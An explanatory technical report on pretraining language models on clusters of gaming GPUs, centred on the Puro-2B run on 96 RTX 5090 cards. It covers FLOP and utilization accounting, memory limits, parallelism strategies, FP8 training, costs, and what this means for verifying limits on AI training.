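# Training AI Models on Clusters of Gaming GPUs: Published Runs and How Far They Scale

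## Gaming GPUs as training hardware, and how training runs are measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at the same time. This makes it useful both for drawing images in video games and for training neural networks, which consists mostly of multiplying large arrays of numbers. NVIDIA, the American company that leads the market for both uses, sells GeForce RTX cards to consumers and datacentre accelerators such as the A100, H100 and H200 to cloud companies and AI laboratories. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) puts the price of an RTX 4090 gaming card at about $2,000 and that of an H100 at about $30,000. Researchers with small budgets have therefore trained language models on gaming cards. For example, *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes training a two-billion-parameter model from scratch on a cluster of RTX 5090s that grew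 from 24 cards to 96.

Such runs also matter for proposed international agreements to limit AI training. Inspectors may be able to track datacentre accelerators, which are expensive and go mostly to large buyers, but gaming cards are much harder to track. If a warehouse full of gaming cards could train a frontier model, meaning one on a par with the strongest systems of the day, a state might train one in secret. How plausible that is depends on what people have trained on these cards so far, how efficiently the cards ran, and how much of that carries over to far larger runs.

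### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the 6ND rule

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining starts from random weights and runs billions or trillions of tokens through the model. At each step, the model predicts the next token at every position (the forward pass). The backward pass then calculates how each weight contributed to the error. These results are called gradients, and an optimizer uses them to adjust every weight slightly. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller, more specific set of text.

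The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a dense model, in which every parameter acts on every token, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice that. The rule leaves out the attention calculation, which relates tokens to one another and grows with the length of the text, but the error is small at ordinary lengths.

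Schultheis and Alistarh pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, using four RTX 4090s. That comes to 6 × 1.5×10⁹ × 3×10¹⁰ = 2.7×10²⁰ FLOP. At the 71,000 tokens per second they measured for a model of this size, the run would take about five days.

Fine-tuning is much easier than pretraining because it uses far fewer tokens. One RTX 4090 can process about 2,700 tokens per second when training a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model with their software. At that speed, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about an hour. Pretraining would take more than a year and a half on 140 billion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

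### Utilization and its denominators

GPUs do not reach their rated speed in training because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other cards, and because some of their work is not matrix multiplication. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the useful training FLOP per second divided by the hardware's peak FLOP per second. Operations repeated only to save memory do not count as useful.

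At 2,700 tokens per second, the card was doing 6 × 7×10⁹ × 2,700 ≈ 113 TFLOP/s by the 6ND rule. The run used BF16, a 16-bit number format, for which the RTX 4090 has a peak of 165.2 TFLOP/s, so its MFU was about 69 percent. Schultheis and Alistarh report 71 percent, based on a more exact count of the operations.

MFU is harder to calculate when a run mixes number formats. The same card can multiply 8-bit numbers (FP8) at twice the BF16 rate, and with FP8 the 7B model trained at 4,300 tokens per second. That is about 181 TFLOP/s, or 109 percent of the BF16 peak and 55 percent of the FP8 peak. Neither percentage is a fair measure of utilization, because only part of the work ran in FP8. Schultheis and Alistarh count 39.2 billion operations per token in FP8 and 3.9 billion in BF16. At the card's peak rates, these would take 142 microseconds in total. The run took 233 microseconds per token,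 so its MFU was 61 percent. The FP8 run was 59 percent faster than the BF16 run but had a lower MFU.

Luo and colleagues use the same kind of weighting. In their run 72 percent of the operations were in FP8 and 28 percent in BF16, and the RTX 5090's peaks are 419 and 209.5 TFLOP/s. The effective peak is then 1 / (0.72/419 + 0.28/209.5) ≈ 327 TFLOP/s. On 24 cards they sustained 238 TFLOP/s per card, which gives three quite different scores:

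| Peak used as the denominator | TFLOP/s | MFU at 238 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 209.5 | 114% |
| FP8 | 419 | 57% |
| Weighted by share of work | 327 | 73% |

An MFU figure is nearly useless for comparing two runs without the peak FLOP/s used as its denominator. Achieved FLOP/s per card is safer to compare, and it also determines how long a run takes.

### Why a 7B model overflows a 24 GB card

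A GPU's speed does not matter if the model does not fit in its memory. Training requires much more memory than the weights alone. The usual optimizer, AdamW, stores two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. In standard mixed-precision training, it also updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits.

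| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 14 GB |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| AdamW average of gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| AdamW average of squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total training state | 16 | 112 GB |

The best gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB of memory. A 7B model's weights and gradients take 28 GB, so they overflow a 24 GB card even without the optimizer's data. Activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, also take memory, and they grow with the amount of text per step.

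The 16 bytes are a convention, and software can reduce them. In *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7B model without any memory-saving method on the A800, an 80 GB datacentre card, and measured 66.7 GB on each card. Their set-up evidently kept fewer or smaller copies than the full recipe. The same configuration ran out of memory on the RTX 3090 and 4090. Schultheis and Alistarh's software can store both AdamW averages and the master weights in 16 bits, and it moves whatever still does not fit on the card to the computer's main memory (offloading). Their single-card 7B runs depend on offloading.

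### Dividing a model among cards

The other option is to use more cards, and then the links between them start to matter. The example here is a 7B model on eight cards, with 32 layers and an internal width of 4,096 numbers per token, both typical of that size.

**Data parallelism** gives each card a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. After each step the cards add up their gradients, an operation called an all-reduce, so every copy receives the same update. In the usual ring arrangement, each of n cards sends 2(n−1)/n times the size of the gradients, or about 24.5 GB here. An RTX 4090's connection to the rest of the computer, PCIe 4.0, carries at most 32 GB/s in each direction, so the exchange takes at least 0.8 seconds. With 500,000 tokens per step, eight cards processing 2,700 tokens per second each would compute for 23 seconds between exchanges, so this delay is tolerable.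 On a 10-gigabit office network, the all-reduce alone would take about 20 seconds. Larger steps make exchanges less frequent, but beyond a certain size they stop improving the model in proportion.

Plain data parallelism doesn't reduce the memory each card needs, since every card still holds all 112 GB. **Sharding** reduces it by splitting the training state across the cards. Zhang and colleagues tested a family of sharding methods called ZeRO, which splits more of the state at each stage. By the 16-byte count, each card needs 38.5 GB if the cards split only the optimizer's records, including the master weights. Splitting the gradients as well lowers that to 26 GB, still too much for a 24 GB card, and splitting the weights too lowers it to 14 GB. Consistent with these estimates, the eight-card RTX servers ran out of memory in tests with only optimizer values and gradients split. With everything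 split, they ran at 22.6 GB per card, including activations and buffers.

Schultheis and Alistarh point out that the first stage requires no extra communication. Splitting the weights always does, because each card must fetch every layer's weights from the others before using them. FSDP, a widely used sharding method, works this way. The fetching takes the same time however much text the card then processes, so throughput is much lower with small batches. On eight RTX 3090s without fast links, Zhang and colleagues got 72 tokens per second with full sharding at a batch size of 1, and 1,173 at a batch size of 16.

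**Pipeline parallelism** gives each card a group of consecutive layers, as on an assembly line. Only the activations at the boundary between two groups have to travel. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens that is 34 MB in each direction, about a millisecond over PCIe 4.0, and even an ordinary network can cope. The cost is idle time. Suppose the line has p stages, the software cuts each batch into m microbatches, and every stage needs one unit of time per microbatch. Each stage then has m units of work, but the last microbatch leaves the line only after m + p − 1 units. The idle share is

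(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 4 stages, the cards are idle 43 percent of the time when there are 4 microbatches and 9 percent when there are 32. Longer pipelines need more microbatches to keep the cards busy. A 70B model has 1,120 GB of training state, so a single pipeline of 24 GB cards with no other sharding would need at least 47 cards. With 32 microbatches, those cards would be idle 59 percent of the time, and getting below 10 percent would take more than 400 microbatches. Stages of unequal length add more idle time, which the formula doesn't include.

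**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside each layer so that all cards work on the same tokens at once. This reduces the memory needed per card and leaves no pipeline to fill, but the cards must combine their partial results in every layer, typically twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Each of these exchanges is called an all-reduce. In the example, each sequence of 4,096 tokens requires 128 all-reduces, and each card sends about 7.5 GB. Over PCIe 4.0 this takes at least 0.23 seconds, while the arithmetic would take eight RTX 4090s 0.13 seconds at peak speed. On eight A100s, whose dedicated links carry 300 GB/s in each direction, the transfers take 0.025 seconds and the arithmetic 0.07. Luo and colleagues used data and pipeline parallelism on their RTX 5090s and avoided tensor parallelism because it requires so much communication between cards.

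### The cards compared

The figures below for gaming cards come from NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA RTX Blackwell GPU Architecture* (2025), and those for the A100, H100 and H200 come from NVIDIA's specifications. NVIDIA's headline speeds for recent chips assume sparsity, a technique that doubles the rated speed by skipping zeros in matrices that have them in a particular pattern. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so all speeds here are dense, which means they exclude this doubling. For the H100, the dense speed is 989 TFLOP/s, compared with the 1,979 on its specification sheet.

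| | RTX 3090 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 | A100 80 GB | H100 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | 71 | 165 | 209.5 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| FP8 peak, TFLOP/s | none | 330 | 419 | none | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Memory, GB | 24 | 24 | 32 | 80 | 80 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Link, GB/s, both directions together | 64 (PCIe 4.0) | 64 (PCIe 4.0) | 128 (PCIe 5.0) | 600 (NVLink) | 900 (NVLink) | 900 (NVLink) |
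| Maximum power, W | 350 | 450 | 575 | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| Purchase price | – | about $2,000 | $1,999 at launch | – | about $30,000 | – |
| Cost per hour | – | – | $0.31 (owner's estimate) | $1.79 | – | $1.22 to $4.00 |

The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Delivers 57-Page Whitepaper on RTX “Blackwell” GPUs* gives the RTX 5090's January 2025 launch price. An H100 costs fifteen times as much as an RTX 4090 but does six times as much BF16 arithmetic, so the RTX 4090 gives about 2.5 times the peak computation per dollar of purchase price.

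The hourly comparison is less reliable. Luo and colleagues conclude that an RTX 5090 offers about 2.7 times as much computation per dollar as an H200. But they compare their own cost of owning an RTX 5090, $0.31 an hour with hardware and electricity spread over five years, with the price of renting an H200, $4.00 an hour on a public platform in August 2026. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists hourly rates of $2.05 at retail, $1.59 at specialised AI clouds and $1.22 at the largest cloud companies. At $2.05, the RTX 5090's advantage shrinks to 1.4 times, and at $1.22 the H200 costs less per unit of computation.

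Gaming cards are clearly less energy-efficient than the H100. An H100 delivers nearly four times as much BF16 arithmetic per watt as an RTX 5090, which is no more efficient than the earlier RTX 4090.

Discussions of national computing capacity often express mixed hardware in **H100-equivalents**, the number of H100s with the same total peak throughput. By BF16 peak, one H100 equals 4.7 RTX 5090s, 6 RTX 4090s or 14 RTX 3090s, and 96 RTX 5090s equal about 20 H100s. These ratios depend on the number format. Unlike the H100, the RTX 5090 has a 4-bit mode, with a peak of 1,676 TFLOP/s, and if 4-bit pretraining became routine, one RTX 5090 would come close to an H100 running in FP8. The conversion also leaves out memory and connection speed. Six RTX 4090s have more total memory than one H100 (144 GB against 80 GB), but it is split across six cards with slow connections between them.

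### What NVIDIA holds back from gaming cards

Some of the gap in the table comes from NVIDIA's product decisions rather than differences in the silicon. Training normally multiplies 16-bit or 8-bit numbers but adds up the products in 32 bits (FP32 accumulation), because long sums lose accuracy in 16. GeForce cards do this at half the speed they reach with 16-bit sums. NVIDIA rates the RTX 4090 at 330.3 TFLOP/s for 16-bit multiplication with 16-bit sums and 165.2 with 32-bit sums, and its ratings for the RTX 3090 and 5090 also drop by half. Luo and colleagues call the limit artificial. Having two ratings also creates another way to miscalculate MFU, since dividing by the higher one would halve a BF16 run's score.

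The RTX 4090 and 5090 lack NVLink, the dedicated connection between datacentre GPUs. The RTX 3090 had a version of it, which Zhang and colleagues found increased training speed by only about 10 percent, but their tests used data parallelism and sharding within one server. Tensor parallelism would have used the link much more.

Without NVLink, the cards must communicate over PCIe, where NVIDIA's driver disables direct transfers between gaming cards. Data from one card goes to the computer's main memory first, then to the other card. The hardware appears capable of direct transfer, since Luo and colleagues re-enabled it with a modified version of NVIDIA's open-source driver, raising the one-way speed between two cards from 31.5 to 56 GB/s. The driver also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network adapter read GPU memory without going through main memory, and they found a way around that as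 well. Schultheis and Alistarh left the restriction in place and rewrote the communication to suit it, which raised a 14B model's throughput from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second on four RTX 4090s in one machine.

The last barrier is contractual: NVIDIA's driver licence. The version dated 25 February 2025 permits GeForce software only on GeForce or Titan cards that the user owns, and says the software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", without defining a datacentre. It also forbids commercial hosting, changing the parts of the driver supplied as binaries, and circumventing any technical limitation. Users may modify the parts supplied as source code, but it is unclear how that permission fits with the ban on circumvention. A second, undated NVIDIA licence for GeForce software has the same datacentre ban but makes an exception for blockchain processing, which the 2025 version does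 not.

These terms have had some effect. Luo and colleagues blame them for the lack of a broad public rental market in RTX 5090s, and say they are why the details of their GPUDirect workaround are unpublished. But the licence's own penalty is termination, which would hardly deter a state that meant to train a model in secret.

### Completed runs and speed tests

Published results on gaming cards are either completed runs, in which researchers train a model to the end and evaluate it, or speed tests, in which they run only a few steps and record tokens per second. Both produce an MFU figure, but the figure from a speed test is easy to overinterpret because it covers so few steps.

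Schultheis and Alistarh ran training steps for a 32B model on four RTX 4090s at 3,400 tokens per second, with an MFU of 51 percent. Fitting such a large model onto small cards is an achievement. The test shows that the training step works and how fast it runs, but it did not produce a pretrained model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would take 640 billion tokens, or six years on this machine.

Settings that make training fast in a speed test can also keep the model from learning. Zhang and colleagues averaged their throughput over 100 steps on random strings of text, which is enough to measure speed but not learning. Their fastest results on the RTX cards used 4-bit quantization, which they warn may stop training from converging. Schultheis and Alistarh raise a milder concern about FP8, since low precision often works in short runs and fails in long ones. In their 1.5B pretraining run on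 10 billion tokens, the FP8 error stayed close to the BF16 error, but only a longer run can show whether that lasts.

A completed run settles such doubts for its own size and duration, because the cards kept working for days or weeks, the error kept falling in the chosen number format, and other people can test the finished model. It is weaker evidence about larger models. The 2B model of Luo and colleagues has a training state of about 32 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which a few cards can share. Their run therefore never needed the constant traffic between cards within a layer, which gaming cards handle worst.

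## A 2-billion-parameter model pretrained on 96 RTX 5090 cards

In August 2026, Luo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, released Puro-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters pretrained entirely on RTX 5090 gaming cards. They trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days and estimate that this cost about $6,900. The run used about 60 times as much computation as Schultheis and Alistarh used to train their 1.5B model on four RTX 4090s. Luo and colleagues also published the weights, training code, data recipe and several intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can check most of the figures against one another.

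### The cluster and the run

Each server in the cluster has two processors, with four RTX 5090s attached to each. One network adapter connects the server to a 400 Gbps InfiniBand network, a type common in supercomputers. The adapter can carry 50 GB/s in each direction, or about 6 GB/s per card when all eight send data at once. Four of the cards reach the adapter directly, while data from the other four must first cross the link between the two processors.

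Training began on three servers with 24 cards in total. The team had twelve servers with 96 cards for the second phase, using computing resources supplied by Yanfu Investments.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | 24 | 96 | – |
| Tokens | 439 billion | 960 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Days of training | 10.4 | 7.2 | 17.6 |
| GPU-hours | 6,009 | 16,505 | 22,514 |
| Median speed per card, TFLOP/s | 238 | 192 | – |
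| Estimated cost | $1,840 | $5,050 | $6,890 |

Luo and colleagues chose gaming cards because, they write, policy and cost constraints put datacentre chips of the RTX 5090's generation out of their reach. The policy constraints presumably include US export controls.

The model follows the design of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but it started from random weights. thu-pacman's *Puro-2B-Base*, the team's model page on Hugging Face, lists 28 layers with an internal width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Those dimensions imply 2.03 billion parameters, with 1.41 billion in the layers, 0.31 billion in the input embedding, which holds a row of numbers for each token, and 0.31 billion in the output layer, which scores every token as a candidate for the next position.

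### Total computation, counted two ways

By the 6ND rule, the run took 6 × 2.0×10⁹ × 1.4×10¹² = 1.68×10²² FLOP. The other way is to multiply the GPU-hours by the measured speed:

Phase 1: 6,009 × 3,600 s × 238×10¹² FLOP/s = 5.1×10²¹ FLOP

Phase 2: 16,505 × 3,600 s × 192×10¹² FLOP/s = 1.14×10²² FLOP

The sum is 1.66×10²² FLOP, so both methods give about 1.7×10²².

The agreement is partly luck, because two errors in the 6ND rule nearly cancel for this model. The rule counts the input embedding as if it were multiplied, though the software only looks up rows in it, and it leaves out attention. A direct count gives 11.7 billion FLOP per token: 8.5 billion for the matrices in the layers, 1.9 billion for the output layer and 1.4 billion for attention.

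The direct count also provides a check on the reported speeds. Dividing tokens by GPU-hours gives about 20,300 tokens per second per card in Phase 1 and 16,200 in Phase 2. At 11.7 billion FLOP per token, those rates equal 238 and 190 TFLOP/s, almost exactly the medians that Luo and colleagues report.

### Faster transfers between cards

The team measured its links with NVIDIA's software restrictions on gaming cards in place and again with direct transfer enabled. For traffic between servers, it compared results with and without the network adapter directly accessing the cards' memory.

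| Measurement | Restricted | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Card to card, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Card to card, both directions together | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
| Delay per transfer | 14.3 µs | 0.4 µs |
| All-reduce, four cards on one processor | 16.3 GB/s | 46.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one server | 14.8 GB/s | 27.3 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.9 GB/s | 19.9 GB/s |

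The highest of these figures, 111 GB/s, is about an eighth of the NVLink bandwidth of an H100 or H200. Transfers also get slower as the group of cards grows, first when traffic crosses from one processor to the other and again when it leaves the server. Luo and colleagues warn that on cheaper machines, heavy direct traffic among many cards can congest the processor's PCIe controller and run slower than it would through main memory.

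By a rough estimate, the software restriction on links between servers would have slowed Phase 1 by about 4 percent and Phase 2 by about 12 percent. Each training step covered 1,536 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 6.3 million tokens. A step took about 12.9 seconds on 24 cards in Phase 1 and 4.1 seconds in Phase 2. A 16-bit copy of all the gradients is 4.1 GB, and in an all-reduce each card sends almost twice that. The exchange takes 0.4 seconds at 19.9 GB/s and 0.9 seconds at 8.9 GB/s. The software restrictions were therefore only an inconvenience for a run of this kind, and Luo and colleagues say the same recipe works with NVIDIA's standard driver at lower bandwidth.

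### Dividing the model to suit slow links

The team's optimizer stores one running average instead of two for most weights, which cuts Puro-2B's training state from 32 GB to about 27 GB. That still leaves little room for activations on a 32 GB card, so the team split each copy of the model across a pipeline of cards. It trained 12 copies in parallel on two-card pipelines in Phase 1, and 24 copies on four-card pipelines in Phase 2.

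Each pipeline ran on neighbouring cards within a server. For every microbatch of two sequences, a card passed 34 MB of activations to the next and later received the same amount of gradients back. A 34 MB transfer takes 0.6 milliseconds at 56 GB/s, while the computation for a microbatch took about 0.2 seconds in Phase 1.

The team avoided tensor parallelism, which would have required far more data transfer. Splitting every layer across two cards would have meant 112 exchanges per microbatch, each as large as the pipeline's single transfer. Together, they would have moved 3.8 GB and taken 67 milliseconds, a third of the time spent computing.

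A pipeline can only go as fast as its slowest stage, and the output layer made an even split impossible. It has as many weights as six ordinary layers. It also runs in BF16, while the matrices in the ordinary layers run in FP8 at up to twice the speed, so at peak rates it takes about as long as nine layers. Luo and colleagues compensated by giving the card with the output layer fewer ordinary layers:

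| | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 | Card 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 18 layers | 10 layers + output | – | – |
| Phase 2 | 9 layers | 9 layers | 9 layers | 1 layer + output |

Counting the output layer as nine layers, the loads are 18 and 19 in Phase 1, and 9, 9, 9 and 10 in Phase 2. This split requires more memory on the first card, which also holds the input embedding. The training software's default placement made this worse by putting the optimizer data for the two largest tables on only a few cards. The team replaced it with a method that assigns each block of data to a card based on the block's size and how much memory each card has left.

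The microbatch size was also a compromise, because larger microbatches keep a card's arithmetic units busier but their activations use more memory. The team timed the model's matrix multiplications at different microbatch sizes and chose two sequences, the smallest size beyond which speed hardly rose.

### Pretraining in FP8

An 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so covering a wider range makes it less precise. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a few unusually large entries widen the range and all the others lose precision. Luo and colleagues gave a separate scale to every group of 128 activations and every 128 × 128 block of weights, so that a large entry affects only its own group or block. This approach comes from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model trained on datacentre GPUs.

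The team used FP8 throughout training, but only for the matrix multiplications in the layers, which make up 72 percent of the operations. Attention and the output layer stayed in BF16, and the master weights and optimizer values also kept higher precision.

The team measured how much FP8 reduces quality by training models of five sizes, from 0.17B to 1.7B parameters, once in each format, with 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, the FP8 model's validation loss, its error on text kept out of training, was 0.0031 to 0.0039 higher, equivalent to wasting about 2 percent of the computation. The 1.7B model trained 1.36 times as fast in FP8, or 1.34 times as fast after accounting for that waste.

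If both formats ran at their peak rates, the gain would be 1.56 times. FP8 falls short of that because it adds conversion work and because the multiplications finish faster than memory can supply data. This affects Puro-2B more than most designs because its layers are narrow. Schultheis and Alistarh got speed-ups of about 50 percent for sufficiently large models and much less for very small ones, where matrix multiplication takes up less of the total time.

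The longest of these paired tests covered 34 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the full run. Nobody trained a BF16 version of Puro-2B on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the 2 percent penalty at that length is an extrapolation. The full run did show that FP8 training stayed stable on gaming cards over more than a trillion tokens, with validation loss falling from 2.730 at the end of Phase 1 to 2.488 at the end of Phase 2.

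Four-bit training could be faster still. In *Quartet II*, Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) ran a speed test of a 1.1B model on a single RTX 5090, reaching 28,000 tokens per second in BF16 and 52,000 in NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. About 60 percent of the time in the 4-bit run went on operations that the format doesn't speed up, but they expect that share to fall in larger models. No one has yet shown that 4-bit training works on gaming cards over a run as long as Puro-2B's.

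### The 73 percent utilization figure

Luo and colleagues report an MFU of about 73 percent, based on 238 TFLOP/s per card and a precision-weighted peak of 327 TFLOP/s. That peak is sound because its 72 percent FP8 share matches a direct count of operations, in which the matrices in the layers account for 8.5 of the 11.7 billion FLOP per token.

But the figure describes only Phase 1, which used 27 percent of the GPU-hours. In Phase 2, each card sustained 192 TFLOP/s, or 59 percent of the same peak. Over all 22,514 GPU-hours, each card averaged 204 TFLOP/s, or 62 percent MFU, which is a fairer measure of the whole run.

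A high MFU is also easier to reach on a gaming card. The RTX 5090 has about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of BF16 arithmetic as an H100, partly because NVIDIA halves the card's rated speed for training, so its arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. In the *Quartet II* test, the single RTX 5090 had no other card to communicate with and reached 92 percent MFU in BF16, which reflects the card's low peak speed as much as the quality of the software.

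### Why each card slowed down on the larger cluster

Quadrupling the number of cards made training only 3.2 times as fast. Luo and colleagues kept the batch at 6.3 million tokens per step, so each card had a quarter as much work between gradient exchanges, but the exchanges did not get shorter. They lengthened the pipelines from two cards to four to reduce the gradient data per card, though longer pipelines also add overhead.

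Some cards sit idle while a pipeline fills and empties. In Phase 1 each pipeline had two stages and 64 microbatches per step, so the pipeline formula gives an idle share of 1.5 percent. In Phase 2 each had four stages and only 32 microbatches, which raises the share to 8.6 percent. The uneven split of layers adds more idle time. At peak rates, the busiest card had about 3 percent more work than the average in Phase 1 and 10 percent more in Phase 2.

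If the gradient all-reduce took about 0.4 seconds on 96 cards, as it does on 24, it would take up 10 percent of the 4.1-second step, compared with 3 percent of the 12.9-second step on 24 cards. Together, these effects would lower throughput from 238 TFLOP/s to about 195, close to the 192 that the team measured. The estimate is rough, because software can hide part of the exchange behind computation and the all-reduce probably slows down somewhat as servers are added. Still, it suggests that these effects explain most of the drop at 96 cards.

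A larger batch would have recovered some of the lost throughput by giving each pipeline more microbatches, but 6.3 million tokens per step is already a lot for a 2B model. The loss grows on clusters of thousands of cards, but how much it grows has to be calculated separately.

### How good the model is

The team compared Puro-2B with two of Alibaba's small models from 2024, using the same software and the same 15 tests for all three. Four tests cover mathematics and programming, and eleven cover reasoning and general knowledge.

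| Average score, percent | Maths and code | Reasoning and knowledge | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40.3 | 60.5 | 55.1 |
| Puro-2B, $4,400 version | 38.6 | 61.7 | 55.5 |
| Puro-2B, final version | 43.5 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.5 | 65.5 | 60.7 |

The $4,400 version had the same Phase 1 but half as many tokens in Phase 2. The final model beats Qwen2-1.5B by 2.7 points and trails Qwen2.5-1.5B by 2.9. Newer small models score much higher. Qwen3-1.7B, whose design it shares, averages 65.3 on the same tests. Puro-2B is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant.

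The scores may be slightly inflated. The team chose its training data by training a 0.6B model on samples from candidate sources and comparing the results on 15 tests, 13 of which are also in the final set. It then picked the final model from several variants by score; the variant that started its last stage slightly earlier got 56.8 instead of 57.8. According to the limitations appendix, nobody strictly checked the whole training set for copies of the test questions. The $4,400 version leads Qwen2-1.5B by only 0.4 points, which could easily come from using the tests to choose data, but the final version's lead is more convincing.

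### What the $6,900 covers

The cost is the 22,514 GPU-hours multiplied by $0.31. The team based that rate on its own cost of ownership over five years, which is about 12,000 yuan ($1,763) a month for an eight-card server. Dividing by eight cards and 720 hours gives 2.08 yuan, or $0.31. Some private providers told the team they charged similar prices.

This calculation assumes the cards are busy every hour for five years. If they were idle half the time, the rate would double. The calculation also covers only a short period of use, but somebody has to own the whole cluster. At $1,763 a month each, the twelve Phase 2 servers would cost about $1.27 million over the five years.

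Luo and colleagues are open about how narrow the figure is. It is the cost of repeating the final run once, with the data ready and every setting known. It excludes:

- failed and exploratory runs
- collecting and processing the data
- the small experiments for choosing data and settings
- networking, storage and ordinary processors
- evaluation and any later fine-tuning
- the researchers' labour, and taxes

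The published results allow a partial estimate of these excluded costs. For comparison with the final model, the team repeated Phase 2 five times with its data in random order, at lengths from a sixteenth of the phase to all of it. Those five runs took about 32,000 GPU-hours, worth $9,800 at the same rate, which is more than the headline run cost. The experiments for choosing data took less computation. The team reports results for 39 samples, with the 0.6B model trained for 8.4 billion tokens on each. By the 6ND rule, these together used about 7 percent of the main run's computation.

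At least 142 billion of the 439 billion tokens in Puro-2B's Phase 1 came from datasets written by other language models. The $6,900 also excludes the cost of training those models and generating that text.

### How much of the saving came from the cards

Luo and colleagues estimate four separate gains. They caution against multiplying them, because each has its own baseline.

| Source of the saving | Estimated gain | Compared with | Available on datacentre GPUs? |
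|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the RTX 5090 | 2.7 to 2.8 times | H200 at $4.00 an hour | No |
| FP8 | 1.34 times | BF16 on the same cards | Yes, from the H100 on |
| Optimizer | 1.19 times | The same optimizer family without the new rule | Yes |
| Data order and averaging | 2.4 times | The same data in random order | Yes |

Only the first gain comes from using gaming cards, and its size depends heavily on the H200 price. With the same mix of number formats and the same 62 percent MFU, the run would take about 4,800 H200-hours. That would cost $19,000 at the $4.00 hourly rate that Luo and colleagues use, $9,800 at the $2.05 retail rate that SemiAnalysis lists, and $5,800 at its lowest rate of $1.22. At that lowest rate, training Puro-2B on H200s would have cost less than the team spent on gaming cards.

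The optimizer gain comes from a method called Hyperball, which directly controls the overall size of each weight matrix and the size of each update relative to it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) add Hyperball to Muon, a recent optimizer that adjusts each matrix as a whole instead of number by number. In their tests on 1.2B-parameter models, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, and about 10 percent more to match ordinary Muon.

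Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each point in training, may give the same improvement as the rule itself. In *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) reproduced the behaviour of such an optimizer by changing only Muon's schedule. Luo and colleagues found the same in a 170-million-parameter test, where Muon alone finished at a loss of 3.073, Muon with Hyperball at 3.029, and Muon with a matching schedule at 3.030. Either way, the improvement does not depend on the type of GPU.

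In Phase 2 the team sorted the text within each source by quality score, where scores existed, and put the better text later. Near the end it held the learning rate constant so that the best text would still have a real effect on the weights, and then averaged six late checkpoints. The result scored 57.8, against 56.0 for the same data in random order. Among the random-order runs, each doubling of Phase 2 added only about one point, so matching 57.8 with random order would cost an estimated $16,600, which is the largest of the estimates and the least certain.

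That figure is far above the $6,900 cost of the most expensive random-order run, and thu-pacman acknowledges that the fitted curve is based on five single runs and has no uncertainty interval. HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, accounts for more than a third of the 1.8-point advantage, because the final model solved 17 more of them. But after the team fine-tuned both versions on the same broad set of instructions, the one trained on sorted data was still 1.2 points ahead on average.

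Comparing Puro-2B with Qwen2-1.5B more cleanly separates the savings due to cheap hardware from those due to better training. Luo and colleagues estimate that training Qwen2-1.5B on rented H100s would cost $84,000, 19 times as much as the $4,400 version of Puro-2B that matches it. Qwen2-1.5B took six times as much computation, because Alibaba trained it on about 7 trillion tokens and this version of Puro-2B was trained on only 0.9 trillion. The remaining factor of 3.2 is the difference in cost per FLOP, which includes the gain from FP8 and the effect of comparing a rental price with an owner's cost. Most of the saving therefore came from needing less computation.

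### A small model trained for a long time

Puro-2B was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter, 35 times the usual rule of thumb of 20. By that rule, the same compute, 1.66×10²² FLOP, would train a better model with about 12 billion parameters and 235 billion tokens. People often train small models for longer than the rule suggests because they are cheaper to run. Luo and colleagues say they also chose the size partly to fit the memory and communication limits of the RTX 5090.

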